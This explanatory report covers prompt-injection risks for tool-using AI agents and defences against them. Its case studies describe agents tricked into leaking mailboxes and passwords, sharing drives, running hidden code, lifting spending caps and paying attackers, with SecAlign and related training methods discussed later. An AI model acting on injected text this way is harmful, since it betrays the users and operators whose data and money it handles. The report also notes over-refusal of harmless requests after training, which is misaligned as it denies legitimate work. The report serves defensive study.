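# Securing AI agents that act on other systems: prompt-injection defences, access limits, keys, output filters and logs

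## How text read by an agent becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and takes steps towards a goal. A chatbot gives its answer to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can send the email, change the customer record or schedule the payment itself. Businesses now connect agents to inboxes, code repositories and customer systems for that reason. Much of the literature on securing agents concerns one weakness, which is that the model follows its owner's instructions but also reads text written by strangers, and cannot reliably distinguish the two. Someone who can place a few sentences where an agent will read them may therefore be able to influence what it does to a mailbox or a ledger.

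Agents also do damage when no attacker is involved, for instance by misreading a vague request, and many of the same controls limit that damage. Attacks are harder to defend against because an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a company gives its finance team an AI accounts assistant. The assistant reads supplier emails, looks up invoices in the accounting system, schedules payments and sends replies. It can also edit supplier records, since suppliers move office and change their phone numbers. An email that appears to come from a regular supplier, whose next invoice is due on Friday, asks the assistant to replace the bank details on file.

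What happens to that email depends on a cycle that engineers call the agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle from the inside for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The accounts assistant would have different tools and the same loop:

1. The harness, meaning the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt. It puts in the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request, which here is to deal with the morning's supplier mail.
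2. The model provider's server turns the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model receives one sequence of them.
3. The model produces more tokens. They form either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness run a function with particular arguments. The first tool call asks for the unread emails.
4. The harness runs the function and appends the result to the prompt. The supplier's email now sits in the same sequence as the operator's instructions, a little further along.
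5. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt. This time the model emits a call to update the supplier's record, with the new account number as an argument.
6. The harness sends the request to the accounting system with the assistant's credential, a key or token that proves who is calling and what they may do. The accounting system checks the credential, finds it valid and changes the record.

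On Friday the money goes to the attacker. The model can only produce tokens, and the harness turned those tokens into a change in the accounting system. The accounting system is an example of a downstream system, which is any system on which tool calls take effect, such as a database, mailbox or payment service. It received a well-formed request from a caller with permission to make it, and nothing in the request showed that it originated in a stranger's email.

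Two details in Bolin's account make the risk greater than a single pass suggests. First, a model may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and the harness sends the earlier conversation along each time, so a sentence from the first email can still be in the prompt when the assistant reaches the fortieth. Second, Codex's sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, covers only the agent's own command-line tool. Tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources, have to enforce their own limits. Locking down the machine an agent runs on therefore doesn't limit what the agent can do in an accounting system it reaches through MCP.

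### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published in September 2022, the software developer Simon Willison described experiments by Riley Goodside on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Willison (2022) explained that applications of the time built their prompts by joining strings. A translation service, for example, would add the user's text to the end of a fixed instruction to translate. Goodside showed that if the user's text contained another instruction, GPT-3 would follow that instead of translating. He then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, and got the same result. Willison regarded this as a security exploit and proposed calling it prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

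Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. In Goodside's experiments the text went straight into the application's input box, which is direct injection. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. Here the attacker has no access to the application, but leaves the text where the application is likely to fetch it, such as on a web page, in a public code repository, or in an email to someone whose mail program uses a language model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat service, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. They compared reading retrieved text to running code from an unknown author. They also observed that an attacker might not have to script each step, because a model given only a goal could work out some of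 them itself. To attack the accounts assistant this way, the attacker needs an email address and a plausible message.

Sources disagree on what counts as prompt injection. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts a user who types malicious content to override a system's instructions as a direct prompt injector. Willison would call many such cases jailbreaking, where a user talks a model into doing something its maker forbids, and reserves "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two dismiss the whole subject, because they see a chatbot that embarrasses its vendor as the vendor's problem. The finance team would not try to defraud itself, so its risk comes from untrusted content, meaning any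 text the agent reads that someone other than its operator or user could have written or changed.

The supplier's email also does not have to look like an attack. It may contain only a polite request of the kind real suppliers send several times a year, with no hidden text and no order to ignore instructions, so a defence that looks only for suspicious wording would miss it. Fraudsters sent such requests to human clerks long before agents existed. The loss is the same whether or not the email counts as prompt injection, which depends on what the operator authorised. If the standing instructions tell the assistant to act on suppliers' requests, the model has followed its instructions, and the failure is that nobody checked who wrote the message.

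### Why databases got a cure and models have not

The comparison with SQL injection suggests that prompt injection should have a fix, because SQL injection has one. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value whatever it contains.

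*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that comparing the two attacks misleads people. It was written by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database already distinguishes instructions, which the engine executes, from data, which it stores or looks up. A language model has no such boundary. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whether they come from an operator's instruction or a job applicant's CV. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain text, mark the untrusted parts, or try to detect attacks. David C argues that all of these add a distinction to a technology that lacks it, so prompt injection may never have a complete cure like the one for SQL injection.

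In a 2022 post, Willison wished for a version of the GPT-3 interface with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 variant already had such slots and was still vulnerable to attack through the data slot. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture.

Current models do receive labels that mark where text comes from. Bolin lists four roles for messages in the initial Codex prompt (system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority), and a tool's output enters the prompt as a distinct type of item. But these labels only influence how a model interprets the text, whereas an SQL engine always treats a parameter as data. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who is speaking largely by how a passage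 sounds, even when its label indicates a different speaker.

The NCSC argument gives good reason to think that models of the present kind cannot themselves provide a guarantee against prompt injection. It includes no figure for how often attacks succeed, and whether better models can make success rare enough has to be measured. David C also hedges the claim, writing "may never" and "a good chance" rather than "cannot".

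### The confusable deputy

David C instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, security engineers' term for a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. The fraudster cannot log in to the company's accounting system, but can use the accounts assistant's access by writing to the assistant. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, typically by making the program check on whose authority it is acting. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the component that would have to make that check is the one the attacker is confusing. Engineers can only lower the chance of an attack succeeding and limit what a successful one can do.

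If an attacker can induce the model to use its tools, the worst case is whatever would happen if the operator gave the attacker those tools directly. This rule is deliberately pessimistic, so that it does not depend on anyone's estimate of how well the model resists. For the accounts assistant, the worst case is equivalent to giving everyone who can email the company a login that edits bank details and schedules payments. Seen this way, the design looks indefensible, although each tool seemed reasonable when somebody added it.

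David C also passes on a design rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, a supplier may submit an invoice and ask when payment is due, so an assistant reading a supplier's email should be able to do about that much. The rule is hard to follow because an assistant with a supplier's privileges cannot do most of what the finance team wanted it for. David C writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it cannot tolerate the risk that remains after such measures.

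The post ends with the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, by which time much of the web relied on databases and few sites had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to better defaults. David C fears the same sequence as companies build language models into most of their software. SQL injection at least had a known remedy that sites could adopt.

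### The lethal trifecta, and harm without a leak

The harm an attacker can do through an agent depends on which combination of tools the agent has. The best-known guide to the dangerous combinations is Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's message, collect confidential data and send it away. Email alone can provide all three, since the inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can reply. An agent can also leak data without sending a message, through an image loaded from the attacker's server or a link that the user clicks.

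Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers had found such leaks. The vendors mostly fixed them quickly, usually by closing the channel that let data out. These fixes protect users of the finished products but do little for people who assemble their own agent from MCP tools, because each tool may be harmless alone and no vendor is responsible for the combination. Willison advises these people to avoid combining all three properties.

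The trifecta describes data theft, but the fraud against the accounts assistant does not involve stealing data. If the company stops the assistant from sending email or contacting any outside address, it removes one of the trifecta's three conditions, and the invoices are much safer from theft. The assistant can still change the bank details in the company's own ledger, and the ordinary payment run will then send the money to the attacker's account. Deleting records or approving a false refund does not require sending data out either.

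In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta advises that, until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can "change state or communicate externally". An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security practice and warns that a design that satisfies it can still fail when a user clicks through a warning without reading it.

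Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomes the rule for including changes of state but raises an objection. Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrusted input and power to change state as safe, and Willison pointed out that such an agent can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without it could still write and communicate, but only to systems that do not matter, such as a sealed test environment. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the accounts assistant has all three properties, and keeps them after losing its email, because a supplier ledger is a sensitive system and editing it is a change of state. This reading answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on which systems the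 operator considers sensitive. A company that thinks of its supplier list as an address book will wrongly conclude that the assistant lacks the second property.

### Where a control could stop the change

Between the arrival of the supplier's email and the loss of the money, a defender has several chances to intervene:

1. Before the model reads the email, a filter could flag it or hold it back.
2. As the model reads it, training could make the model less likely to act on the request.
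3. The harness could fix the list of steps before opening any email, so that the text of an email cannot add one.
4. When the model emits the call to change the record, a check outside the model could refuse it or refer it to a member of staff.
5. The part of the system that reads mail could sit in a separate zone with no route to the supplier ledger.
6. The assistant's credential could lack permission to edit bank details.
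7. The accounting system could hold any new account number until somebody has telephoned the supplier.
8. A filter on outgoing messages could stop a reply that gives away invoices or other suppliers' details, though it would not undo the change to the record.
9. A log of the change could let staff notice and reverse it before Friday, or work out afterwards what happened.

Filters at the first point often use a model, and the second depends entirely on the agent's own model, so each works only some of the time. The Frontier Model Forum calls such controls probabilistic, in contrast to deterministic controls such as permission limits, which work the same way however persuasive the email is. David C emphasises deterministic safeguards. Their weakness is that somebody has to decide in advance what the assistant should never do, and a rule that forbids changes to bank details also blocks legitimate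 ones.

### How much to hand over

Official and industry advice differ on how much of this work to give to an agent. In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with the Australian Cyber Security Centre as lead author. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They suggest first asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

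One of their hypothetical scenarios closely resembles the case of the accounts assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only on the day of deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. No alert sounds and the audit logs look normal, because every action took place under an identity the organisation trusts.

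The agencies' position on restricting agents to low-risk tasks is not entirely consistent. They open by noting that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, and later they advise on human approval for high-stakes actions. A reader could take the restriction as a starting point that organisations may move beyond as controls prove effective. The advice to deploy agents incrementally supports that reading, but the word "only" in the restriction does not. The joint position appears to be current, as the Canadian edition, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), has a modification date of 10 September.

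The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published in June 2026, a month after the joint guidance, does not limit the kinds of task agents can be given. It recommends combining controls at the level of the model, the surrounding system, the harness and the tools. The Forum says that restricting an agent's scope reduces the damage from a successful attack but can make the agent less useful, so deployers should weigh the two. It thinks deterministic controls alone may not strike the right balance. The Forum's members build the models that power these agents and have a commercial interest in their wide use, while security agencies answer for breaches and bear none of the cost of work that stays manual. Neither document contains measurements showing how much usefulness is lost for a given gain in safety.

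The UK's later advice falls somewhere between the two. In interim guidance issued in August 2026, the NCSC asks organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, then apply stronger controls as autonomy rises, according to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). The NCSC also warns against relying on the model's built-in safety features. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the same emphasis on sandboxing, oversight and tight access.

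For the accounts assistant, the agencies' and the Forum's advice differs less in practice than the wording suggests. Both would want a person to approve a change of bank details, since an error there is costly and hard to reverse. The Forum also suggests that email agents process mail only from trusted senders, but that would not have helped here, because the message appeared to come from a supplier the company knew and may have come from that supplier's hijacked mailbox. The two bodies seem to disagree about routine payments to accounts already on file. The Forum's approach would probably let the assistant schedule them, within limits. On a plain reading of the agencies' advice, the assistant should match invoices to orders and leave payment to someone else.

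## Attacks on agents in use

How much work a company can safely give an agent depends partly on whether anyone carries out these attacks outside a laboratory. The public evidence varies in strength. When researchers manipulate a commercial product, they show that it was vulnerable on the day they tested it. Hostile text on a live website shows that somebody attempted an attack, but not that an agent obeyed it. A loss that the victim or vendor confirms is the strongest evidence, but few are on record.

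### Demonstrations on commercial products

The best-documented demonstration is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security first carried out in January 2025 on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's office software. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. Copilot could read the victim's email and any files the victim could open. The attacker sent the victim an email from outside the organisation, with hostile text worded like ordinary business correspondence. When the victim later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot could retrieve that email along with the internal documents. It would then put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the victim's own software send them to the attacker. The victim did not have to click anything, and would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

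Microsoft already had a classifier that screened incoming text for injection, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved sites that limited where the chat window could load content from. Aim's researchers got past all three. Reddy and Gujral argue that a hard separation between outside text and the organisation's own files, which Copilot lacked, could have blocked the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published the details in June. The patches reportedly also let organisations keep outside email away from Copilot in some contexts, though Copilot then misses some relevant messages.

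Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that the product was in commercial use, since Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, regards it as an extended version of the leaks already found in other products. It was worse than most of them because it required no click.

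By July 2026 researchers were concentrating on agents that operate a web browser or a programmer's computer. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four attacks in about ten days. The security firm LayerX disclosed another that month, after testing six AI browsers that included OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* reports that, in controlled tests, hostile text on a single web page got all six to copy their users' login details and send them to the attacker. The browsers' safeguards depended on the model's understanding of its situation, which the page could change, and evidently no check outside the model stopped a password from leaving. OpenAI fixed Atlas, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act, and the other three vendors did not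 respond.

One of Constantin's four cases used a forged click instead of deceptive text. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click to start one of the built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, which would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The Claude extension never checked whether the click was real. This is an ordinary confused deputy problem, which a developer can fix by verifying the click, although Constantin presents the July attacks as a single flaw and Adversa AI traces them to the lethal trifecta.

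On 8 July, the AI Now Institute published a demonstration that asking a coding agent to vet code as a safety precaution can itself expose the user to attack. According to openmatter in *Industry Updates*, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked coding agents to vet an outside code library, but text in the library's documentation led the agents to run a hidden program on the user's machine instead. The agents were working in autonomous mode, so the user saw no request for approval. The same text worked unchanged on four models from two vendors.

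Approval requests don't always stop an attack. The security firm Zenity sent a malicious email to a user of Claude in Chrome, who then asked the assistant to summarise the inbox. According to Notebookcheck, the assistant leaked the contents of the mailbox and shared the user's whole Google Drive with the attacker, even in the mode where it asks for approval before acting.

Researchers were still finding such failures in the autumn. In October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reported on a type of instruction file that coding agents routinely read. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale then tested ten frontier models on payments, and nine of them bypassed the user's policies and lifted spending caps. If an agent can lift its own spending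 cap, the cap protects the user only as long as the model resists persuasion.

### Hostile text on live systems

The payment sites that the security company Zscaler found in mid-2026 are the closest published parallel to an attack on an accounts assistant. The main example in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* is a website posing as documentation for a Python package. It targeted coding agents that could browse the web and make payments. Text hidden from human visitors presented a developer licence, at about three dollars, as the way to fix a programming error. Zscaler built an agent with those two abilities and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. The agent paid with 4 of the 26 models tested: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

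Zscaler left out the spending limit to see how far the attack could go. A limit might not have helped. Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested to SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to stay within agents' usual limits. Requiring approval for any payment to a new recipient would have suited this attack better. No vendor could remove the sites with a patch, and Zscaler responded by adding them to what its products detect.

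A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, to get agents to treat it as genuine. Two of the 26 models misjudged it, each in a different test, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site for comparison.

Zscaler reported no evidence that an agent outside the laboratory paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks the payments may come from earlier scams. The site also showed human visitors the same request for payment. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, nevertheless lists financial losses as a result of the campaigns, so anyone who counts incidents from such databases will count this one as a theft. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated.

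Reports from different vendors can also overlap. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, described live web pages with hidden text aimed at agents. One sought a $5,000 payment, and another tried to make agents buy running shoes. Zscaler lists the shoe site's address among those connected with the licence scam, so the two companies were partly describing the same operation. Unit 42 calls the technique "actively weaponized" but knew of no confirmed success against a working ad-review system, the target in its most prominent case.

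*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a case in which hostile text came from a legitimate company. In December 2026, a developer was using an AI agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider. The agent was running on the developer's computer, where it could find the login name, configuration files and the address of the project's code. Error responses to routine queries contained instructions to send back those details, along with the agent's task and operating instructions. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did.

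The usual authenticity check did not help, because the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. The developer's set-up needed a rule that a tool's output can supply data but cannot give the agent new tasks. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text and described it as a measure against automated abuse, but the text was prompt injection regardless of the motive. The company said it would stop writing such measures as prompts. It blamed a high rate of requests, although the developer had triggered the response with a single request.

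### Confirmed losses

Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, confirmed a compromise in February 2026. Two months earlier, it had set up an AI agent, running on Claude, to sort the problem reports ("issues") that people file on its public GitHub page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start this agent by filing an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine that hosted it. It had narrow permissions on Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that publishes new releases, and that process had access to the publishing credentials.

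The hostile text was in the title of an issue. Cline says only that an attacker could have used this route, but *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to one particular issue. On 17 February, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a public registry of software packages. The release also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, and stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads, though the number of developer machines may differ because automated systems download packages too. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no theft of data. Its users had still lost control of what was installed on their computers, and a more malicious attacker could have installed harmful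 software.

An agent that reads text from anyone should not have been able to run commands, and Cline now compares this to letting every GitHub user run them. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline acted only when he published it on 9 February. Cline has since removed the AI sorting, stopped its release process from using the shared storage, and replaced its long-lived publishing tokens.

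In May 2026 an attacker stole cryptocurrency through Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transfers, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* indicates that a membership token in the wallet had widened the range of transfers the wallet could make. Grok responded to a hostile encoded message in a public post by issuing a transfer instruction, and Bankr signed it and sent three billion tokens to the attacker. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at about $174,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker reportedly returned 80% to 88% of the money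 under public pressure, though AMBCrypto notes that official statements had not fully verified this.

Bankr signed the transfer in response to Grok's post, without any check that someone entitled to spend the money had asked for it. Bankr responded publicly that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr itself doesn't hold the wallet's keys. But the attacker never controlled Grok's account. They only had to influence one post, because Bankr treated it as an order to pay.

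### How often it happens

The most careful count of injections, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), it confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. That is about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000.

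About 81% of the injections came from the sites' own operators, as in the Alibaba Cloud case. Many aimed to protect content, identify AI visitors or improve a site's reputation, and most were not attempts at theft. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Summarising a page carries little risk, though, and these figures do not show how often an agent with a payment tool would pay.

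Google searched monthly Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages each and found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of pages behind that percentage, so the rise could represent a few sites or many.

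A security vendor reports a much larger figure. In Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of longer malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts the company observed in May. Check Point counted long payloads, which it considers more typical of attacks that arrive through content or agents, rather than indirect injections themselves. In its press release, it called the increase "consistent with" indirect injection becoming routine. A headline in Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* omits this distinction and states that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold.

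A rate near 1% is about a thousand times the share of web pages that Khodayari and colleagues found to contain injections. The two figures are compatible because the first covers prompts passing through a vendor's products and the second covers archived web pages. Vendors see only the traffic of their own customers, who may be more attractive targets than most or more worried about attacks. A fivefold rise over two months could also come from new customers or a more sensitive detector.

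A detection also does not mean that an attack succeeded, and sometimes there was no attack. More than half of the 27,860 matches that Khodayari and colleagues first found in Common Crawl turned out to be harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same difficulty. Check Point Research's summary includes no error rate for its detections.

Both web studies can also miss attacks, because they began by searching for known phrases, which a politely worded request would not contain. Common Crawl leaves out private mailboxes and most social media, so neither study could have found the email in EchoLeak or the post used to empty Grok's wallet.

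The confirmed losses are probably also skewed towards those that outsiders could see. Cline's rogue release appeared in a public registry, and the Grok transfer appeared on a public blockchain. An employee whose assistant leaked a file might not notice. If an accounts assistant changed a supplier's bank details and the company paid a fraudster as a result, the company would probably record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud.

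## Training models and screening what they read

Most of the attacks described so far worked because a model acted on text that it should have treated only as information. A developer can train the model not to act on such text, mark untrusted text to show its origin, or screen the text before the model reads it. These defences change how often a hostile email leads to a harmful tool call, but they don't change the agent's permissions.

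### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) attributes prompt injection to models often giving a sentence from a web page the same priority as the developer's instructions. It proposes that models rank the developer's system message first, then the user's message, then tool outputs, and follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

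To learn this, a model needs examples of lower-ranked text that it should obey and examples that it should ignore. To create the first kind, Wallace and colleagues split a request with several parts, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across the different ranks and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For the second, they inserted hostile instructions, many written by an attacking model, and trained the model to answer as if they were absent.

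This training raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for types of attack not included in the training. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attackers.

OpenAI has since added a rank for developers between the system message and the user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises the model more heavily during training for breaches near the top.

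A trained ranking depends on the harness labelling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labelling as a security requirement because training makes the model give more influence to text with a privileged label. A harness that files a stranger's email under the user's role would therefore strengthen any attack in the email. Forged labels inside a tool's output can have a similar effect, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds.

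The ranking also leaves open what to do when instructions don't conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states OpenAI's current rule. The model starts with every possible response and works down the ranks. Each instruction narrows the set of acceptable responses, but the model ignores any instruction that would leave none. A low-ranked instruction therefore counts as long as it is compatible with everything above it. The supplier's request to change the bank details, for example, is compatible with an order to deal with the morning's supplier mail.

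Wallace and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training their model never to follow an instruction in a web page or tool result, and listed this as something to refine. An accounts assistant trained that way would tend to resist the fraudulent request, but it would also ignore genuine ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 78 papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found the same problem across the field. Many defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing what the agent reads, but fail on tasks where the agent has to act on it.

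### StruQ and SecAlign

A second line of research tries to give language models something like the parameterised queries that protect databases. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single prompt with a structured query, in which the developer supplies the instruction and the data separately. Ordinary software then joins the two with reserved markers whose tokens appear nowhere else. It deletes any copies of those markers from the data, repeating the search until none are left, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary.

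The model needs training to respect that boundary. Chen and colleagues left half of their training examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example included data, they inserted a second instruction into the data and used a response to only the first instruction as the correct answer. The instruction and the data still reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the separation is only learned behaviour.

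The tests used two open models with about seven billion parameters each. Hand-written attacks, which tried to make the model print a fixed phrase, succeeded at most 2% of the time. Computer-optimised attacks succeeded much more often. The strongest, which requires access to the model's internal workings, still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed.

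Two of the StruQ researchers, working with colleagues at Meta, attributed StruQ's weakness to its training objective, which raises the probability of the right answer. A language model can produce so many different answers that making one more likely does little to make a particular wrong one less likely. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the model with both a wanted and an unwanted answer. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes the function but ends with a stray question about dinosaurs. The wanted answer is the function, and the unwanted answer is a reply about dinosaurs. Software can build such examples by combining entries from an existing dataset, so nobody has to write attacks or grade answers.

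Training then minimises this quantity:

$$
L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(\text{wanted})-g(\text{unwanted})\,]\big),\qquad g(a)=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(a)}
$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}(a)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $a$ to the input with the planted instruction, and $p_{\text{old}}(a)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy made before training began. So $g(a)$ is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant, set to 0.1. The penalty falls as the wanted answer gains probability over the unwanted one, with both measured relative to the original model. The comparison with the original discourages changes that would damage the model's other abilities.

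On Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, the best optimised attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time without a defence. StruQ cut these figures to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%, with no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. The result is more impressive because the attacks in the test were far more sophisticated than those in the training data. But the injected task was again to print a fixed phrase, so the test is weak evidence of how well the defences would protect an agent that holds a long conversation and has a payment tool.

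The same group later used an improved version to build a 70-billion-parameter open model that includes a defence. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reported breaking defences of this kind with attacks tailored to the model's architecture.

### Training against a simulated attacker

StruQ and SecAlign trained models on attacks chosen in advance. The large laboratories now use programs to find attacks that work on their own models, then train the models on those attacks.

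Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5:

1. They wrote a large set of imaginary conversations in which a model used tools and had access to private information.
2. Automated attackers produced injections that made the model leak that information.
3. For each successful attack they generated a safe response, by adding a warning to the prompt, and used a classifier to discard any response that still followed the attacker.
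4. They trained the model on the conversations and safe responses, and added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and adjusts.

On a fixed set of 1,799 attack prompts, the success rate was 92% against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The drop may also reflect changes between the two versions other than the training. When attackers could adapt to Gemini 2.5, however, one method succeeded in 94.6% of tests involving a calendar tool, which the training had not covered. Shi and colleagues write that without this second test they would have overestimated their model's resistance to attack. They suspect Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack in plain language, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better.

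Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a target model against an attacking model. Each task contains a rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. The attacker gets a limited number of tries against the current version of the target model, receives the results, and submits its best attempt. The target model then answers several times, and the program scores the answers. As the target model improves, the attacker has to find stronger attacks to succeed. The tasks are deliberately simple because a program that looks for a PIN is harder to fool than a model acting as judge.

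A model could easily score well by refusing everything, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, a measure of helpfulness fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

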